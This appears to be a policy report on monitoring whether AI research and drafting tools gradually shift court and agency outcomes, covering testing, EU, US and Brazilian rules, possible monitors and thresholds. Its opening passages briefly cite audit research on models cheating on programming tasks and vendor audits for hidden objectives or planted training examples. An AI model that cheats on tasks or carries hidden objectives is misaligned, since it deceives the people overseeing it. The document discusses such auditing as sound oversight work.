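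Many tests are easy to recognise as tests. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well automated audit conversations about programming could pass for real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models did not cheat significantly more or less often. Greater realism therefore does not always change the findings, at least for cheating on programming tasks. Telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment likewise did not change its perfect score in the car-accident case.

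Courts can make realistic tests more easily than most auditors, because they have real files and real users. A clerk could submit old, unpublished cases through an ordinary account, mixed with the day's work and phrased as a judge would normally phrase them. The two versions of a paired file should be submitted on different days or from different accounts, so the tool never processes them together. If the results differ from those of an openly labelled test, the court should investigate why.

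### What can a court test when it only rents the model?

A court that rents a commercial model usually cannot see its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. But as Sargeant points out, outsiders can still test its behaviour. What they can learn depends on how much the vendor cooperates:

| Test | What the court needs |
| --- | --- |
| Paired tests, repeated runs and reworded questions | An ordinary account and suitable files |
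| Comparison between vendors | An account with each vendor |
| Checking what summaries omit | An ordinary account and lawyers to mark the important facts |
| Rerunning fixed cases before an update | Advance notice and early access to the new version |
| Finding out whether the vendor's instructions cause a lean | The hidden instructions, or a version without them |
| Searching for planted training examples | The training data, or an independent auditor who can see it |
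| Examining the model's internal activity | The weights, or an independent auditor who can see them |

The first three tests could reveal many accidental leans, and a court could start them without anyone's permission unless its contract forbids testing. They would not show where a lean came from, but a court can stop using a tool without knowing that.

Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where possible, but says they may request its standing instructions, the results of the vendor's own bias tests and details of changes made by resellers. Under the GSA clause, vendors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. But the vendor decides which changes meet that standard, and may report one only after officials have started using the new version. A fixed set of test cases would let an agency check each new version for bias itself.

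Some vendors look for hidden objectives before releasing a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such an audit of Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic, which has since built AI agents to automate part of the work. A developer can use training data and internal measurements that its customers never see, but it is also checking its own product. The developer is unlikely to know which small differences matter in a particular housing court, so the court would have to write tests for those.

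## What do current rules require, and who could do the monitoring?

Most current rules on AI in courts and agencies require people to check a tool's output and make decisions themselves. These rules help prevent invented citations and careless delegation. To detect a gradual shift in outcomes, someone must also record when people use a tool and compare results across many cases, but few rules require this.

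| What the rule requires | Where such a rule exists | Could it reveal a gradual shift? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody delegates a decision to AI | US federal courts, as advice | No, because a judge can follow a one-sided memo and still make the decision |
| Users disclose AI to the people affected | EU, from December 2027 | Only if someone collects the disclosures and compares outcomes |
| A person approves each result | England and Wales, as advice | No, because that person sees one file at a time |
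| Users test the tool before relying on it | US federal agencies, for some tools | It could reveal a lean, but not whether people follow it |
| Software logs each use | Brazil's courts; EU, from December 2027 | Not alone, but researchers need the log to link a shift to a tool |
| Users monitor outcomes | US federal agencies, for some tools | Yes, if they compare who wins and who loses |

### Rules and advice for judges

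US federal judges have only interim guidance on using AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to all judges and staff and later described in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions and independent checks on everything a tool produces. A judge could follow all of this and still adopt the slant of an AI-drafted memo, because the checks could confirm that every cited case was real without revealing the slant.

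The federal judiciary has also been working on formal rules, but mainly about evidence. Proposed Rule 707 deals with machine-generated opinions that a party presents at trial without an expert witness. In October 2025 the Administrative Office knew of no pending AI proposals in the committees for civil, criminal, appellate or bankruptcy rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were moving slowly towards shelving the judiciary's AI project. Given the lack of other proposals, that project was probably the work on evidence. Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not affect a judge's use of a research tool.

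State courts set their own AI policies. California's Judicial Council lets each court adopt generative AI or ban it, as Clough (2025) reported in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*. New York's courts introduced an interim policy for judges and staff in October 2025, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025).

Two state bills would go further. The R Street Institute describes California's SB 574 as the first bill of its kind to bar judges from delegating decision-making authority to AI. The state Senate passed it in January 2026, though a California bill also needs the Assembly's approval and normally the governor's signature. A ban like this would stop the judges or private arbitrators it covers from letting a chatbot pick the winner, but it would not affect a judge who read a chatbot's summary and then decided.

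*New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (Observer Today, 28 November 2026) describes New York's S.10741, then newly introduced. The bill would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority, but judges could still use AI. A judge would not break this rule by relying on a tool that cited only real cases but regularly missed the ones that best supported tenants.

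The National Center for State Courts sorts AI uses by risk in a framework that the R Street Institute reproduces. The center rates legal research and drafting opinions as "moderate" risk and recommends actively checking the output for accuracy. It rates sentencing recommendations as "high" risk and calls for human review and a human decision. Both safeguards apply to one document or case at a time, so neither would reveal a systematic bias in a research tool.

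The revised guidance that judges in England and Wales received in October 2025 also relies mainly on human oversight. Sargeant found that nobody had evaluated human oversight in a tool in use in the UK. Scotland's courts service set a clearer limit in April 2025, when it said it was neither using AI for judicial decisions nor considering it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published voluntary guidelines for courts in 2025 that include auditability among their principles.

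### What counts as high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave examples:

| What the tool does for a court | Status under the draft |
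| --- | --- |
| Drafts a judgment or the reasons for it | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches published case law and summarises the results | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, as a procedural or preparatory task |
| Checks a finished draft judgment for facts it does not address | Exempt, as an improvement to completed human work |
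| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Outside the category |

The exemption for preparatory tasks covers work that comes before the assessment of a case and has very little effect on it, such as indexing files. A tool loses the exemption if it recommends a result in a specific case or builds profiles of people. The vendor initially decides whether its own product qualifies.

The draft is stricter than the US rules for agencies in one important way. A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to review the output, whereas US agencies can avoid extra safeguards by arguing that AI output is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

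But the draft exempts some of the tools that could most easily shift outcomes unnoticed. A timeline can leave out the tenant's second complaint about a leak, and a search engine can put the landlord's cases first. The draft says elsewhere that ranking material is usually more than a narrow procedural task, yet every search engine ranks its results. It treats a keyword search differently from a tool that selects precedents by analysing the facts, but a search using a full description of the dispute in ordinary language would fall somewhere between the two.

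Whether a tool counts as high-risk also depends on the purpose its vendor intended, so a general office chatbot could fall outside the category even if judges use it for legal research. The Act can transfer the vendor's duties to an organisation that gives such a product a high-risk purpose, so a court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research might take on those duties. A judge's private use of a chatbot would be much harder to supervise.

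### What will European courts have to do?

A court that uses a high-risk tool will have to monitor how it operates and assign trained people to oversee it. The court must also tell people when the tool helps make decisions about them. The version of *Article 26* on the European Commission's website, which predates the 2026 amendments, requires users to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the vendor and the supervising authority.

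These duties would help detect a gradual shift only if the court chose to look for one. The court monitors the tool according to the vendor's instructions, which might cover reporting crashes and wrong citations but not which side wins. It is also unclear whether a 2-point rise in landlords' win rate would count as a risk to fundamental rights if each ruling was lawful.

Logs must be kept for at least six months. A court with 2,000 landlord-tenant cases a year would need nearly ten years of results to detect a 2-point change, so it could meet the requirement and still delete almost all the evidence.

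These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to courts' high-risk tools from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The regulation's two main stated reasons for its changes are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Some older systems may stay outside the rules for longer under a grace period described in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

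### US agencies and Brazil's courts

The White House budget office's rules for agencies come closer to requiring outcome monitoring. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they could not properly reduce its risks. The memo covers the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, but not courts or legislatures. It creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a badly monitored tool could not sue under it.

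FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists seven practices that agencies had to adopt by 3 April 2026, including testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring for adverse impacts. Such monitoring could detect a gradual shift if an agency compared approvals and refusals over time, but it could also mean counting complaints.

Compliance was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the required information for the 90 high-impact tools it was using. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Agencies can also waive a requirement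 that would seriously obstruct critical work, but they must publish the waiver.

Brazil has binding rules specifically for courts in Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which replaced a 2020 resolution. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the new resolution bans some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge, belonged to the working group that prepared the council's rules on generative AI, so she is well informed but not a neutral observer.

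The resolution lets judges decide whether to mention generative AI in a ruling it helped them write. But the court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This record is very close to the log researchers would need. Since only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, it would be far more complete than anything outsiders could reconstruct from the rulings. It would still miss judges who used a private chatbot on their own phones.

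### Who could do the monitoring?

Each possible monitor lacks something. The ratings below are general judgments, and they would vary between countries.

| Monitor | Access to data | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court administration | Best for court results | Knows the courts, but may have few statisticians | Low, since it often chose the tool | Low |
| Auditor general | Good for agencies, often limited for courts | Strong on audits, weaker on case law | High for agencies and courts, lower for the legislature | Moderate |
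| Inspector general | Good within one agency | Knows that agency's work | Moderate | Moderate |
| Independent researchers | Only what others release | Strong on statistics | High, if the vendor does not fund them | Low for the court |
| Vendor | Good for the tool's use, poor for case results | Best on the tool | Low | Low for the court |
| Dedicated public body | Depends on the law that creates it | Could combine law and statistics | High, if the law protects its budget and appointments | Highest |

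Court administrations already hold most of the records needed for monitoring, but they do not always use them. The Administrative Office of the US Courts told the Senate that it did not systematically track, at national level, even the cases in which judges had acted over AI problems in court filings. A court administration that had spent two years persuading judges to adopt a tool would also have an incentive to play down poor results.

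Auditors general are better placed to examine agencies. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms and found that six failed to meet basic requirements. But most auditors general report to the legislature, so they would be less independent when examining how AI had affected bills. Outside researchers could do more of that work, because legislatures publish most drafts.

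Inspectors general work inside US agencies and can demand internal documents. A president can remove them, as Donald Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The federal courts have no inspector general.

Vendors can see when people use a tool and which version, but they usually don't know who won the case. They should supply data to a monitor, but their own assurances would not be enough, because a finding that a tool shifts outcomes would hurt their sales.

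The EU will give some of these powers to existing authorities. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's amended text, data protection authorities or equally independent bodies will supervise high-risk AI in the justice system. They can obtain the vendor's documentation and its training and testing data, as well as the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have not been enough. They would have better access to the tool than almost any researcher, but Article 74 does not give them a record of who won each case.

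For courts, the best arrangement is probably for the court administration to keep the records and an outside body to analyse them and publish the results. Judges and independent researchers can work together, as they did in Pakistan, where the judiciary helped to build JudgeGPT and let researchers study its use. A small country might not need a new body if its auditor general or data protection authority could hire a few statisticians and former judges. For agencies, Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended considering a public body to audit automated decisions, and such a body could be a model.

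### Would monitoring threaten judicial independence?

Judges have good reasons to worry about outsiders measuring their decisions. A government could use the figures to pressure judges it dislikes, and lawyers could use them to steer cases towards judges likely to favour their side. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices.

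A monitor does not need to publish anything about individual judges, because it is testing the tool. It could report that landlords' win rate was 2 percentage points higher in courts that had the tool, without naming the judges. The French ban covers the use of judges' identities, so anonymous aggregate figures like this would probably be lawful, though a French court could disagree if someone could identify the judges from them.

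Totals can still reveal an individual judge's results in small courts. Suppose two judges decide equal numbers of landlord-tenant cases, and the court reports that landlords won 55%. A judge who knows that landlords won 50% of their own cases can calculate that the other judge's rate is 60%. Publishing results only for groups of at least ten judges would largely prevent this.

The analysts need more detail than the public does. They have to know which cases came before the same judge to allow for differences between judges. The court could replace judges' names with random codes and keep the key. In France, the legislature might have to authorise even this, because anyone with the key could turn the codes back into names.

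EU law also gives monitors a reason to avoid judging individual decision-makers. The Act exempts software that only looks for patterns in completed decisions and leaves any response to proper human review. Under the Commission's draft, a tool loses this exemption if it also evaluates the decision-makers' personal characteristics.

Anonymous figures still carry risks. Judges who knew that landlords normally win 40% of cases might hesitate to depart from that number, even when the law or the facts had changed. A government unhappy with tenants' victories could also blame them on a faulty tool and demand its removal. Courts should therefore keep the figures out of judges' performance reviews. China's FaXin system, by contrast, records whether judges agree with the AI. The government should not be able to suspend a court's tool. Article 74 supports this, since it forbids supervisors to interfere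 with judges acting in their judicial role.

### A minimum package

None of the laws and guidelines described above includes everything needed to detect a gradual shift. The package below is an inference from their gaps and from the sample sizes that detection requires.

For each case, the court's software would automatically log the tool, its version, the task and the timing, as described earlier. The court would link this log to the result, including settlements and withdrawals, and keep both for at least ten years. It would also keep the vendor's standing instructions for each version of the tool. Judges' questions and AI memos could stay confidential.

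**Publication.** Once a year, the court administration would publish the number of cases involving each tool and the outcomes by region and case type. The figures would cover the years before courts adopted the tool and, where possible, similar courts without it. Outside researchers could apply for the coded case records. The administration would also publish test results for each new version of the tool and list every alarm, including false ones, so that outsiders could judge how the administration had responded.

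**Thresholds.** The exact numbers are less important than setting them before anyone sees the results. A reasonable starting point would be:

| What happens | Required response |
| --- | --- |
| A new version changes the results of 1,000 fixed test cases by a net 3 points or more towards one side | The court delays the update until someone explains the change |
| A court's monthly chart passes its alarm limit | The administration checks for other causes within 30 days |
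| Outcomes in courts with the tool differ by at least 1 point from those in comparable courts, two years running | The outside body investigates and publishes its findings |
| The investigation finds that the tool probably caused the change | The people responsible for the tool suspend it or publicly justify keeping it |

If 100 of the 1,000 test answers changed at random, a net change of 3 points would occur less than once in 250 updates. The 1-point threshold suits only a national comparison, because it needs at least 37,800 cases in each group.

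Most of this monitoring would take little work once the software recorded the data. Confirming a suspected shift would take much more, because people would have to decide some files again without the tool. At two hours each, 1,000 files would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than a year of one person's work. An agency could reserve this step for when the simpler checks had already found a possible shift.

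A presiding judge could suspend a tool in one court, and a committee of judges could suspend it in all of them. The committee should not consist of the people who bought the tool. In an agency, the head or an official the head chose would decide, but the inspector general could demand a public explanation. A legislature's presiding officers would decide for its drafting tools. The outside body could recommend suspension but not order it. If, within 60 days of that recommendation, the people responsible had neither suspended the tool nor published their reasons for keeping it, access would end automatically until they did one or the other.
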